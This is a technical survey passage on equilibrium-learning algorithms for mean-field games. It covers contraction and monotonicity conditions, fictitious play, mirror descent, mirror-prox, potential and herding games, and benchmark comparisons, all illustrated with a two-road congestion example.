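One can in principle check the conditions in this section before training, because they concern the game itself. The stage-game condition for MF-Q lacks this advantage because it concerns every set of Q-values that training produces. The constants K₁, L₁ and ω of Akbaş and colleagues follow directly from the rewards and transition probabilities. The sensitivities d₁, d₂ and d₃ are harder to determine, because d₁ describes the solution of a decision problem for every possible mean field.

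The resulting temperature thresholds are often much higher than necessary. In a simple left–right congestion game, Cui and Koeppl proved convergence only for temperatures above 1 but observed it from 0.7. The thresholds are much worse for longer games. For the version with the bonus in the objective, their bound on the sensitivity of the Q-values can grow at every step by a factor exponential in the total reward divided by the temperature. With ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and temperatures of at least 1, that factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Akbaş and colleagues avoid this factor by using the fact that the smoothed maximum never changes by more than its inputs do.

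A more practical approach is to try several temperatures, keep the lowest one at which the iteration settles, and measure the exploitability of the resulting policy. If the model is known, measuring exploitability requires solving one more Markov decision process. Low exploitability means that an agent can gain little by deviating while the others follow the policy, so the policy is an approximate equilibrium whether or not any contraction condition holds.

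A contraction at high temperature proves that the equilibrium is unique only for the regularised game, and the original game can still have several. For example, if drivers choose between two otherwise identical roads and prefer the busier one, enough smoothing makes an even split the only fixed point. In the original game, everyone taking the first road and everyone taking the second are both equilibria.

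## Guarantees from aversion to crowds

Monotonicity restricts the direction in which agents react to one another, whereas contraction limits how strongly they react. If drivers dislike traffic, a road becomes less attractive as it fills up, so drivers always have a reason to move back towards balance. Lasry–Lions monotonicity, the precise form of this condition, guarantees that there is only one equilibrium crowd, however strong the aversion is. Convergence proofs for two standard algorithms, fictitious play and online mirror descent, also rely on it, although these algorithms may need smaller steps when the aversion is stronger.

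### The condition and what it rules out

Let μ(s, a) be the share of the population that is in state s and takes action a. Guo and Laurière define monotonicity by two requirements:

- Transition probabilities do not depend on the mean field.
- At every time step, any two different distributions μ and μ′ satisfy

Σ [R(s, a, μ) − R(s, a, μ′)] · [μ(s, a) − μ′(s, a)] < 0,

where the sum runs over all states and actions.

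Each term multiplies a change in reward by a change in the number of agents who receive it. The sum is negative if rewards fall, on average, where the population becomes denser. Any part of the reward that does not depend on the crowd cancels out, so it can take any form. Some proofs need only the weak version of the condition, which allows the sum to be zero.

In the two-road game, let x and x′ be two possible shares on road A. Moving from x′ to x changes the share on A by x − x′ and the reward on A by −(x − x′). On B, the share changes by −(x − x′) and the reward by x − x′. Multiplying each road's change in share by its change in reward and adding the two products gives −2(x − x′)², which is negative whenever x and x′ differ.

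The same game fails the stage-game condition for MF-Q, partly because other drivers can hurt a driver on A by crowding onto it. This harm helps the game satisfy monotonicity, since it gives drivers a reason to leave A.

### Why there is only one equilibrium crowd

Suppose that (π, μ) and (π′, μ′) are both equilibria and that μ and μ′ differ. Write ⟨R(μ), μ′⟩ for the total reward of an agent whose own states and actions follow μ′ while the crowd follows μ. Neither equilibrium leaves an agent anything to gain by copying the other:

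⟨R(μ), μ⟩ ≥ ⟨R(μ), μ′⟩ and ⟨R(μ′), μ′⟩ ≥ ⟨R(μ′), μ⟩.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

⟨R(μ) − R(μ′), μ − μ′⟩ ≥ 0,

which contradicts monotonicity.

The argument requires transitions that don't depend on the crowd. An agent that uses π′ among the crowd μ must still end up with the distribution μ′, which would fail if, for example, heavy traffic also slowed the agent down. The requirement excludes epidemic models in which the chance of infection depends on how many people are already infected, but it keeps the finite-population error from growing exponentially with the horizon.

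The crowd is unique, but the policy may not be, because a policy can prescribe anything in states that nobody visits. Different policies may also produce the same crowd if rewards depend on where agents are but not on what they do there.

The proof does not depend on the size of the interaction. If traffic costs were 1,000 times as high, the sum for the two-road game would be −2,000(x − x′)², and the equilibrium would still be unique. But the softmax iteration from the previous section would contract only at temperatures above 500, rather than above 1/2.

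However, even a weak attraction to crowds violates the condition. Suppose drivers gain 0.1 times the share on their own road, and B still carries an extra penalty of 1/4. The sum is positive, but A is always the better road, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to take A. Monotonicity is therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

The difference between strict and weak monotonicity matters when a population plays rock-paper-scissors. Each agent receives the share of the population that its choice beats, minus the share that beats it. Each gain for one choice is an equal loss for another, so the sum in the monotonicity condition is zero for every pair of distributions. The game is therefore weakly but not strictly monotone, and its only equilibrium is an even split. Some algorithms converge to that split, while others circle around it forever.

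### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, has agents respond to the average of past crowds instead of the latest one. Update k has three steps:

1. Compute a best response to the average mean field so far.
2. Compute the mean field that arises if everyone uses that response.
3. Move the average towards this new mean field, giving it a weight of 1/(k + 1).

This is a damped fixed-point iteration whose steps shrink over time. In the two-road game, if everyone starts on A, the average share on A goes through 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3 and 4/7, and reaches 5/8 at the seventh update. After k updates, this average is within 1/(k + 1) of 5/8. The best responses never settle, because each sends all the drivers to one road.

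Step 3 averages distributions, not action probabilities. To recover a policy, one divides the average share of agents that are in state s and take action a by the average share in state s. If transitions don't depend on the mean field, this policy reproduces the average mean field exactly.

Exploitability is easiest to follow in continuous time. Let μ̄ be the average at time t, b the distribution that a best response to μ̄ produces, and E = ⟨R(μ̄), b − μ̄⟩ the exploitability. The average moves towards b at the rate

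dμ̄/dt = (b − μ̄)/t.

Three things change at once. As μ̄ approaches b, the gap between them closes, which lowers E at the rate E/t. The best response may change too, but this has no first-order effect, because b already maximises the reward. The rewards also change with the crowd. Together,

dE/dt = t ⟨dR/dt, dμ̄/dt⟩ − E/t.

The term in angle brackets relates a change in rewards to the change in population that causes it, so monotonicity makes the term zero or negative. Therefore t · E never increases, and exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t. Guo and Laurière credit Perrin and colleagues (2020) with the convergence proof. Weak monotonicity is enough, so the result covers rock-paper-scissors.

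With discrete steps, the best response can switch completely from one update to the next. Each switch can then add a constant to k · E, so the same calculation no longer shows that E goes to zero. The discrete-time proofs therefore assume more. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) lists two proofs that need strict monotonicity and give no convergence rate. *Learning Regularized Monotone Graphon Mean-Field Games* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) cites one that gives a rate, but it also requires the game to have a potential, a single function that captures every agent's incentives.

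### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent averages Q-values instead of crowds, and it does not need a best response. Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the mean field of the current policy.
2. Compute the Q-function of that policy against this mean field.
3. Multiply the Q-function by a step size α and add it to a running total.
4. Take the softmax of the running total as the new policy.

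The softmax acts on a running total, so it does not introduce the bias seen in the previous section. In the two-road game, the difference between the totals for A and B stops changing only when both roads have the same cost, which happens at 5/8. Changing the softmax temperature only rescales the step size.

Exploitability need not fall steadily here, so the proof tracks a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium policy π* to the current policy π. In a single state it is

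D = Σₐ π*(a) log(π*(a)/π(a)),

which is zero only when the two policies agree. In a game with many states, D adds up these terms over all states and times, weighted by how often equilibrium agents visit them. If the steps are infinitely small, D changes at the rate

dD/dt = ⟨R(μ) − R(μ*), μ − μ*⟩ − ⟨R(μ*), μ* − μ⟩.

The left-hand term is zero or negative by monotonicity. The other term subtracts what an agent would lose by leaving the equilibrium, and that loss cannot be negative. D therefore never increases. In the two-road game, D changes at the rate −2(x − 5/8)², so it keeps falling until the drivers reach equilibrium.

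Pérolat and colleagues (2022) proved that this continuous-time process converges under strict monotonicity. In rock-paper-scissors, both terms are zero, and the population circles the even split at a constant KL divergence. The fictitious-play guarantee still holds in that game because it concerns an average.

Discrete steps add an error of order α² to each change in D. In rock-paper-scissors, this error makes the population spiral outwards, however small the constant step. In the two-road game, small steps converge but large ones do not. Starting from an even split, a step size of 1 gives shares on road A of 0.56, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.62. A step size of 8 gives 0.88, 0.11, 1.00, 0.55 and 0.81, and the shares keep jumping.

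The 5/8 split is stable only for steps below about 4.3. If all costs were ten times as high, the limit would be 0.43. The strength of the interaction therefore limits the step size, although it does not affect uniqueness.

### Guarantees for the current policy

Guarantees for average policies are hard to use with neural networks because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. One has to store old policies or train another network to imitate the mixture. A last-iterate guarantee avoids this problem.

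Entropy regularisation makes such guarantees easier to prove. Zhang and colleagues studied regularised games on graphons, functions that describe how strongly each pair of agents interacts. An ordinary mean-field game is the special case in which all pairs interact equally. They proved that a version of mirror descent with exact Q-values has an error of about K^(−1/2) after K updates. This was the first convergence rate for a discrete-time algorithm in monotone graphon games. Isobe and colleagues do not count it as a last-iterate result.

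Isobe and colleagues obtained a much faster rate for the current policy in regularised games with ordinary mean fields. Their regulariser penalises KL divergence from a reference policy, with a temperature T. In continuous time the penalty adds a term to the equation for D, so that

dD/dt ≤ −T · D.

This gives exponential convergence even if the original game is only weakly monotone. For discrete steps, they showed that the error is at most a constant times α²D, so it shrinks with D and the step size can stay constant. Each update multiplies D by at most 1 − αT/2 if α is below a limit that depends on the temperature, the reference policy, the horizon and the number of actions. If α and T are both 0.1 and this α is below the limit, D halves within about 140 updates. Unlike the contraction results, the theorem holds at every positive temperature.

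Isobe and colleagues proposed a proximal-point method to remove the bias that regularisation introduces. Like prior descent, it updates the reference policy after every round, and each round solves the regularised game exactly. They state, without giving a rate, that the policies converge to the set of equilibria under weak monotonicity if rewards are Lipschitz and the initial policy gives every action a positive probability.

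The proof outline contains a step that fails in the two-road game. The step requires any policy outside the equilibrium set to earn strictly less against the equilibrium crowd. But when 5/8 of the drivers take A, both roads give the same reward, so every policy earns the same. The method still converges in this game. At any temperature, the share of drivers taking A ends each round strictly between its previous value and 5/8. The outline also drops a term that measures how far the policy moves in each round, and keeping that term may be enough to repair the general argument.

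Solving every round exactly is impractical, so their algorithm runs a limited number of mirror-descent steps before it updates the reference policy. They tested it on a game in which walkers on a ring want to be near a bar but not in a crowd. Exploitability kept falling when they updated the reference policy, but with a fixed reference the algorithm did not find the equilibrium accurately. They have not proved a convergence rate for this practical version.

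### Looking one step ahead

Mirror-prox prevents the outward spiral in a different way. It makes a trial update, computes the costs that the trial population would produce, and then uses those costs to update the original population. Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues (2026), in *Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria*, apply this idea to static games, in which each agent chooses once. If pᵢ is the share choosing option i and Cᵢ(p) its cost, the two steps are

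qᵢ ∝ pᵢ exp(−α Cᵢ(p)),

new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ exp(−α Cᵢ(q)).

Each step needs only the current costs. The step size can stay constant, with an upper limit that depends on how quickly costs change with the population. In the two-road game this limit is 1.

Their guarantee applies to the average of the trial populations under weak monotonicity. It bounds the Minty residual, which differs from exploitability in the crowd that determines the costs. Exploitability uses the costs that the candidate population itself produces. The Minty residual uses the costs that some other population produces, and measures how much more the candidate would pay than that population. After K rounds, the largest such difference is at most

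log(1/m)/(αK),

where m is the smallest initial share of any option. For a comparable form of mirror descent with shrinking steps, the known bound is of order K^(−1/2).

A small Minty residual can still leave a noticeable incentive to deviate. In the two-road game, the residual is half the squared distance from 5/8, while exploitability is roughly proportional to the distance itself. With α = 0.9 and an even initial split, the bound on the residual after 100 rounds is 0.0077, so the share could be off by 0.12 and exploitability could be as high as 0.19. The actual average share is only about 0.003 from equilibrium. In general, when costs are Lipschitz, a Minty residual of ε guarantees an exploitability of order √ε.

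*Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026), by the same team, extends the method to games that unfold over time. Each iteration updates the distribution of states and actions, along with a multiplier that plays the role of the value function, without solving an agent's full decision problem. Transitions must again be independent of the mean field. The terms that describe the agents' movement then cancel in a comparison of two populations, leaving only the monotone costs.

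During the iterations, the average distribution can violate the equation of motion by placing agents where none could have arrived. For finite-state games, Bayraktar and colleagues correct this by keeping the average policy and recomputing the population from its starting distribution. After K iterations, the corrected average has an exploitability of order K^(−1/2), so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations.

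The table compares these guarantees. All of them require transitions that do not depend on the mean field, and most also require Lipschitz rewards. "Strong" monotonicity means that the sum in the definition is at most a negative constant times the squared distance between the two populations.

| Method | Monotonicity | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, continuous time (Perrin and colleagues) | Weak | Average mean field | Exploitability of order 1/t |
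| Mirror descent, continuous time (Pérolat and colleagues) | Strict | Current policy | None given |
| Regularised mirror descent (Zhang and colleagues) | Weak | Not the last iterate; regularised equilibrium | About K^(−1/2) |
| Regularised mirror descent (Isobe and colleagues) | Weak | Current policy; regularised equilibrium | Exponential |
| Proximal point, solved exactly (Isobe and colleagues) | Weak | Current policy | None given |
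| Mirror-prox, static games (Bayraktar and colleagues) | Weak | Average population | Minty residual of order 1/K |
| Mirror-prox, static games (Bayraktar and colleagues) | Strong | Last, best and average populations | Rates in distance to equilibrium |
| Mirror-prox, dynamic games (Bayraktar and colleagues) | Weak | Corrected average | Exploitability of order K^(−1/2) |
| Mirror-prox, dynamic games (Bayraktar and colleagues) | Strong | Average population over time | Distance of order K^(−1/2) |

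### Crowds in a concert room

Guo and Laurière compared seven kinds of algorithm in a simulated concert room. The room is a 15 × 15 grid with walls, and the crowd starts on 20 cells. Over 20 time steps, agents can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. They prefer to be near two points on the bottom wall, receive a small penalty for moving, and lose c · log μ(s) when a share μ(s) of the population is in their cell. Half of the tests had no noise, and in the other half a random extra move followed each step with probability 0.5.

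Transitions do not depend on the crowd, and the congestion term makes the game weakly monotone. It is not strictly monotone because two populations can have the same distribution over cells while choosing different actions. Every equilibrium still has the same distribution of agents over cells.

Every algorithm started from random movement and made 1,000 updates. The researchers calculated all expectations exactly, so there was no sampling error. With mild congestion (c = 1), mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 did best, with a final exploitability of 0.0077 without noise and 0.00075 with noise. Plain fixed-point iteration and its softmax version kept oscillating at high exploitability. Damping with a fixed weight of 0.01 was slow and eventually oscillated when there was no noise.

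With strong congestion (c = 10), the same mirror-descent step of 0.1 left the policy far from equilibrium at both noise levels. A step of 0.01 worked much better:

| Final exploitability at c = 10 | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, step 0.1 | Remained high | Remained high |
| Mirror descent, step 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Softmax fictitious play | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious play | Above 0.53 | 0.17 |

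These values are not directly comparable with those for c = 1, because the congestion rewards are ten times as large. But the failure of the larger step fits the pattern in the two-road game, where costs ten times as large require a step one-tenth the size. The logarithm makes the problem worse. Guo and Laurière add about 10⁻²⁵ to the share before taking the logarithm, so at c = 10 an empty cell can be worth up to about 576 more than a full one. A difference that large would change the odds between two actions by a factor of e⁵⁷ in a single update with a step of 0.1, and by about e⁶ with a step of 0.01.

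The best algorithm also depended on the setting. In a 7 × 7 maze with c = 1, mirror descent with the larger step again had the lowest exploitability, at 0.045 without noise and 0.000095 with noise. Monotonicity guarantees that these games have a single equilibrium crowd, but the continuous-time theorems do not establish which step size will reach it in 1,000 updates.

### Displacement monotonicity

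When agents have positions in continuous space, another condition can replace Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Displacement monotonicity compares what happens when individual agents move, instead of comparing how many agents are at each place. For a static game with cost C(x, μ) at position x, it requires

E[(∇C(X, μ) − ∇C(X′, μ′)) · (X − X′)] ≥ 0

for every way of pairing a random agent X from μ with an agent X′ from μ′. Here ∇C is the gradient with respect to the agent's own position. Roughly, the further an agent moves in some direction, the more it costs to go further, even after allowing for the movement of the crowd.

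This condition can hold when agents prefer to be near each other. Suppose each agent's cost is half its squared distance from the population's average position. The expectation above is then the variance of X − X′, which is never negative. The Lasry–Lions condition fails here because agents prefer to gather. If each agent's cost also includes half its squared distance from a fixed point, the only equilibrium has all agents at that point.

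Bayraktar and colleagues point out that strictly positive displacement monotonicity in a static game forces all agents to the same position in equilibrium. The condition therefore cannot hold in a static game where the crowd spreads out over several equally good places, as the drivers do. For games that unfold over time, Guo and Laurière note that displacement monotonicity can guarantee uniqueness over any horizon, including in some models of crowd motion. Bayraktar and colleagues also cite earlier work by Charles Meynard that proves convergence rates for a look-ahead method when displacement monotonicity holds strongly enough.

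*Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* (Meynard, 2026) instead studies a version of fictitious play that averages the agents' actions. If half the past responses were to drive at 40 and half at 60, agents would now drive at 50, whereas ordinary fictitious play would keep half the population at each speed. Meynard proves convergence for games with a potential, even when random shocks affect the whole population at once. Each agent's cost must be convex in its own position and action, but its dependence on the crowd need not be monotone in either sense, so the theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

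## Guarantees when there are several equilibria

Contraction and strict monotonicity each imply that a game has only one equilibrium population distribution, so neither can hold when agents want to match one another. For example, if people benefit from using the same messaging app as everyone else, there is one equilibrium in which everyone uses one app and another in which everyone uses its rival.

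Weak monotonicity allows several equilibria. *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) presents an algorithm whose guarantee, including an explicit rate, still holds in that case. But when transitions are independent of the crowd, any mixture of two equilibrium crowds in a weakly monotone game is also an equilibrium crowd. This is not true of the two apps, because if a quarter of the people used one and the rest used the other, the quarter would want to switch.

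Finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary continuous game is PPAD-hard, so an efficient method for matching games has to use some other structure. Some known algorithms reach an equilibrium but give no control over which one, some reach a chosen equilibrium, and some reach only a stationary point, where a gradient vanishes but agents may still gain by deviating.

### Drivers who follow the crowd

If the congestion effect in the two-road game is reversed, a driver's reward is the share of drivers on the same road, minus 1/4 on road B. When a share x of drivers is on road A, the reward is x on road A and 3/4 − x on road B. Road A is better when x is above 3/8, and road B is better when x is below 3/8. The game therefore has three equilibria, at x = 0, 3/8 and 1, with rewards of 3/4, 3/8 and 1 respectively.

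With a softmax response, the new share on A is

B(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((3/4 − 2x)/T)).

Its slope is (2/T) · B(x)(1 − B(x)), the same expression as in the congestion game but with a positive sign. At T = 0.1 the fixed points are 0.0006, 0.342 and almost exactly 1, and the slope at the middle one is about 4.5. A damped update with step α has slope 1 − α + 4.5α = 1 + 3.5α there, which exceeds 1 for every positive step, so damping slows the departure from the middle point but does not prevent it. With α = 1/4 and a starting share of 0.350, the share moves to 0.357, 0.370, 0.397, 0.449 and 0.541, and then continues towards 1.

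More smoothing restores the contraction but makes the result less accurate. At T = 1, the iteration converges from any start to a share of 0.62, which is far from all three equilibria and has an exploitability of 0.19.

### Potential games

A potential game has a single function F of the crowd from which all the rewards derive: the reward of an option is the rate at which F rises as more of the population chooses it. For the reversed two-road game,

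F(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2 − (1 − x)/4.

The slope of F is 2x − 3/4, which equals the reward for A minus the reward for B. F is 1/4 when everyone takes B, about 0.11 when 3/8 of the agents take A, and 1/2 when everyone takes A.

If transitions don't depend on the crowd, a crowd is an equilibrium exactly when no small shift of the population raises F to first order. An algorithm that finds a stationary point of F has therefore found an equilibrium, but not necessarily a maximum of F. For example, F is at its lowest at the equilibrium at 3/8.

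A game has a potential only if adding agents at one place affects the reward at a second place just as adding agents at the second affects the reward at the first. Effects that are the same everywhere don't matter. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, because more scissors players help those who play rock, while more rock players hurt those who play scissors.

The main convergence result is for fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of past crowds. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play*, studied agents who move through continuous space and time, with independent noise in their movements. They work with costs, so their potential Φ should fall. It combines the cost of movement with the potentials of the running and final costs. They show that update n changes Φ by at most

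−aₙ/(Cn) + C/n²,

where C is a constant and aₙ ≥ 0 measures how far the new best response departs from average behaviour so far. The terms C/n² have a finite sum and Φ cannot fall forever, so the sum of aₙ/n must also be finite. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, aₙ cannot stay above any positive level. It also changes slowly from one update to the next, and this forces it to zero.

If the costs are smooth enough, the theorem guarantees that every limit point of fictitious play is an equilibrium. The whole sequence is guaranteed to converge only if the equilibrium is unique, for instance because the costs are also monotone. If there are several equilibria, fictitious play approaches the set of equilibria, but the theorem does not guarantee that it settles on one or determine which one.

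In the reversed two-road game, the average share converges to a limit that depends on its starting value x₀. If x₀ is below 3/8, the best response is always B, and the average after k updates is x₀/(k + 1), which tends to 0. If x₀ is above 3/8, the average tends to 1.

Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo also recall a statement that solutions are exactly the minimisers of Φ. This holds for a convex potential, but the analogous statement fails in the reversed game, where 3/8 is an equilibrium even though it is the worst point of the potential.

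Geist and colleagues (2022) studied potential games in the discrete setting with discounted rewards. Guo and Laurière describe fictitious play in potential games as a kind of Frank–Wolfe method. This standard optimisation method replaces F by its tangent at the current point and moves towards the maximum of that tangent. Here the maximum is a best response, and the tangent's increase from the current point to the maximum is the exploitability.

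### Herding games

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games*, compare what one agent gains by changing policy with what everyone gains by changing together. They consider long-run average rewards and a stationary crowd. Let W(π) = J(π, μ(π)) be what each agent earns when all use π. A game is κ-herding if, for some ρ > 0 and all policies π and π′,

W(π) − W(π′) ≤ ρ [J(π, μ(π)) − J(π′, μ(π))] + κ‖π − π′‖.

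The case κ = 0 is called fully herding. Suppose the population in such a game uses π and one agent could gain g by switching to π′. The bracket is then −g, so W(π′) is at least W(π) + ρg. A change that benefits one agent would therefore benefit everyone if all made it. Individual improvement thus increases W, so W acts much like a potential.

In the standard example, transitions don't depend on the population, and the reward for being in state s is μ(s)ᵖ, with p > 0. W is then the sum of μ(s)ᵖ⁺¹ over all states. W is convex, so it lies above its tangents, which gives the condition with ρ = p + 1. With two states and p = 1, Zeng and colleagues find equilibria with most of the population in one state or the other, and infinitely many policies that produce an even split.

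Despite its name, the condition excludes many games in which agents follow the crowd. The reversed two-road game would be fully herding without the charge of 1/4 on B. With the charge, both roads are equally good at the 3/8 equilibrium. When π is that equilibrium, the bracket is therefore zero for every π′, and the condition would require 3/8 to give the lowest average reward. But drivers earn slightly less at x = 7/16, about 0.367 against 0.375. The smallest κ that works in this game is about 0.18. Every Lipschitz game is κ-herding for some κ, so only the size of κ matters.

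At each step of the algorithm, the agent takes one action, observes the outcome, and makes small updates to its policy, its estimate of the mean field and its estimates of future reward, so the algorithm needs no inner loop to compute a best response. Zeng and colleagues prove that the smallest squared policy gradient in the first k steps is of order k^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms, plus an error proportional to κ. They assume that the effect of the agent's starting state fades quickly under every policy, and that repeated simulation can find the mean field produced by a fixed policy.

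They then convert this into a bound on exploitability of order k^(−1/4), plus an error of order √κ. For a fully herding game, halving the bound would take 16 times as many samples. The conversion assumes that the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which measures the policy's sensitivity to its parameters, all exceed a fixed positive constant. Their softmax policy cannot satisfy this assumption because its matrix always has a zero eigenvalue. This is because adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

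Ignoring that direction would not be enough, because the other eigenvalues also approach zero as a policy becomes deterministic. A policy that almost always takes a bad action can then have a gradient close to zero. For softmax policies, the argument as written therefore guarantees only a stationary point. Proving convergence to an equilibrium also requires showing that the policy keeps exploring. Zeng and colleagues note that with discounted rewards, sufficient exploration can replace the Fisher assumption.

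### Strategic complementarities

A game has strategic complementarities if its states and actions can be ordered so that an agent gains more from going higher when others go higher. In the reversed two-road game with A ordered above B, the advantage of A over B is 2x − 3/4, which rises with the share on A. In a game with several states, a higher state or action today must also make higher states tomorrow more likely.

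Best responses can then be chosen so that a higher crowd produces a higher response. Let F now denote such a response map from one crowd to the next, and let μₖ₊₁ = F(μₖ), starting from the lowest possible crowd, μ₀. Since μ₀ ≤ μ₁, applying F to both sides gives μ₁ ≤ μ₂, and so on, so the sequence never decreases. It also never exceeds an equilibrium μ*, because μₖ ≤ μ* implies F(μₖ) ≤ F(μ*) = μ*. If the response is continuous, as a softmax is, the sequence converges to the lowest fixed point. By the same argument, starting from the highest crowd gives the highest fixed point.

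This guarantee applies to a chosen equilibrium and requires no bound on how strongly agents react. In the reversed game at T = 0.1, plain iteration reaches 0.0006 when started from 0 and just below 1 when started from 1. It reaches only these two extreme equilibria, so it cannot find the one near 3/8. The congestion game lacks this guarantee because its response reverses the order.

*Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Lee, Rengarajan and colleagues, 2020) presents learning algorithms for this class. They are designed to find a "trembling-hand-perfect" equilibrium, in which agents randomise to some extent and account for how this affects their rewards.

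### Equilibrium as a minimisation problem

One could also look for equilibria in any game by minimising exploitability directly. In the reversed two-road game, exploitability equals x(3/4 − 2x) below 3/8 and (1 − x)(2x − 3/4) above. It has minima at all three equilibria and maxima between them at 3/16 and 11/16. Descending from 0.35 therefore leads to 3/8, the equilibrium that the damped softmax moves away from.

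But exploitability usually has kinks, as it does here at 3/8, and evaluating it once requires solving a whole decision problem. *MF-OMO* (2022) replaces it with a smoother objective in three sets of variables: the mean field at every time step, an estimate of the value of each state, and a slack for each action that records how much worse it is than the best one. The objective is the sum of three terms:

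- the squared error in the equation that moves the population from one step to the next;
- the squared error in the equation that links values, rewards and slacks;
- the slack of each action multiplied by the share of the population taking it.

All three are zero only at an equilibrium. If rewards and transitions are Lipschitz and the objective is at most ε², exploitability is at most a constant times ε, plus ε². The constant grows exponentially with the horizon if transitions depend on the crowd, and polynomially otherwise.

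The convergence theorem applies to projected gradient descent, which takes a step downhill and then moves to the nearest permitted point. It requires rewards and transitions to have continuous second derivatives and to be "definable". Definable functions include polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and finite combinations of them. Definability excludes functions that oscillate infinitely often, on which gradient descent might fail to converge.

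Under these conditions, every equilibrium has a neighbourhood such that, if the algorithm starts there, the exploitability of its iterates tends to zero. If the equilibrium is isolated, the iterates converge to it. When there are finitely many equilibria, each is isolated, so the algorithm can find all of them from suitable starting points, including those that no best-response dynamics would reach.

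The guarantee is local, so it covers only starts close enough to an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, so a user who doesn't already know roughly where an equilibrium is cannot tell whether a start is close enough. From other starts, the method may stop at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium, and Guo and Laurière point out that the objective can have local minima above zero. A user can at least detect such a failure by computing the objective and checking whether it is above zero.

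One class of games allows a complete search. Suppose rewards are linear in the mean field and transitions are independent of it. In equilibrium, for each state, action and time, either the slack is zero or nobody takes the action. Once we choose one of these two possibilities for every combination, a linear program remains. The reversed two-road game has four cases:

| Slack on A | Slack on B | Solution |
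|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | x = 3/8 |
| Zero | Road B empty | x = 1 |
| Road A empty | Zero | x = 0 |
| Road A empty | Road B empty | None |

This procedure always finishes and can find every equilibrium, but the number of cases doubles with each combination of state, action and time step. Two states, two actions and 11 time steps already give about 1.8 × 10¹³ linear programs. Games with linear rewards can therefore be PPAD-hard even though the procedure solves them in finite time.

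### Testing the algorithms across classes

*Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eight algorithms on stationary games with discounted rewards. Its hand-built games include contractive, monotone, potential and cyclic games, and games whose transitions depend on the population. Every algorithm was given the exact model, and the paper reports each one's results at its best hyperparameter setting, so they show what each method can do when well tuned.

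One of the eight, MF-PSO, assumes no monotonicity, potential or contraction, but it has no convergence guarantee. It keeps a set of candidate policies, usually 200, and measures the exploitability of each. Each candidate then moves towards both its own best policy so far and the best policy so far across the whole set.

Fictitious play converged even in some non-monotone games that its theorems do not cover. Online mirror descent often reached low exploitability on the hand-built games, particularly the cyclic one, but was very sensitive to its settings. The contractive game was only a sanity check, because its best response never changes.

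The clearest example of several equilibria is a line of seven positions with two bars, where agents like being near a bar and also like company. Mirror descent and MF-PSO found different equilibria. Magnino and colleagues state that there are exactly two when the attraction to crowds is strong enough, with everyone at one bar or everyone at the other. Without random movement there are more, because no agent gains by leaving a crowd at any of the seven positions. In their test, the reward for company was 60 times the share of agents at one's position, and the penalty was 15 per step from the nearest bar. If everyone gathers at the far end of the line, two steps from a bar, each agent earns 60 − 30 = 30 per period, while an agent who leaves for an empty bar earns nothing.

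Having several equilibria did not make the bar game hard for MF-PSO, which reached an exploitability of about 10⁻⁵ with only 50 candidates. In a crowd-averse game on an 11 × 11 grid, exploitability was still 0.64 with 800 candidates. MF-PSO has to set 21 action probabilities in the bar game and several hundred in the grid game, so the size of the policy seems to matter more to this kind of search than the number of equilibria.

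Magnino and colleagues also generated random games in which the crowd affects both rewards and transitions, so the games need not have any of the structures above. Its effect on rewards and its effect on transitions could each be additive or multiplicative. The table gives the average final exploitability over ten games of each type.

| Algorithm | 5 states, additive transitions, multiplicative rewards | 5 states, both multiplicative | 25 states, both additive | 25 states, multiplicative transitions, additive rewards |
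|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fixed-point iteration | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| MF-PSO | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

MF-PSO did best on the first type of small game and worst on both types of larger game. With 400 states its exploitability was about 5.3, while plain iteration and fictitious play stayed below 0.001.

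Plain iteration's success in the larger random games is surprising, because it never converges in the two-road congestion game. It always returns a deterministic policy, so its low exploitability means that most of the larger random games have an equilibrium, or a close approximation to one, where agents need not randomise. That makes them easier than games where the population must split in exact proportions.

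The averages also hide occasional failures. For plain iteration on the small games with both effects multiplicative, the standard deviation of exploitability is 0.219, three times the mean. These figures would result if nine games were solved almost exactly and one was left with an exploitability of about 0.73. An algorithm without a guarantee can therefore succeed on nearly every game and still fail badly on the next, which is a reason to measure exploitability each time. Magnino and colleagues recommend displaying the equilibrium as well, because two policies with equally low exploitability can send the population to different places.

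## Learning from samples and in finite populations

Most of the guarantees for fixed-point iteration, fictitious play and mirror descent assume that the algorithm is given the rewards and transition probabilities. An algorithm that learns from experience has to estimate them.

Many sample-based methods replace the known model with a simulator that takes any mean field, state and action and returns a random reward and next state. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, call this a "population generative model" and object that real systems rarely provide one. For example, to sample the delay on road A when it carries 70% of the traffic, someone would have to send 70% of the drivers there.

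A method's sample complexity is the number of observations it needs to bring its error below ε. Averaging n independent noisy observations leaves an error of order 1/√n, so order ε⁻² is a natural benchmark.

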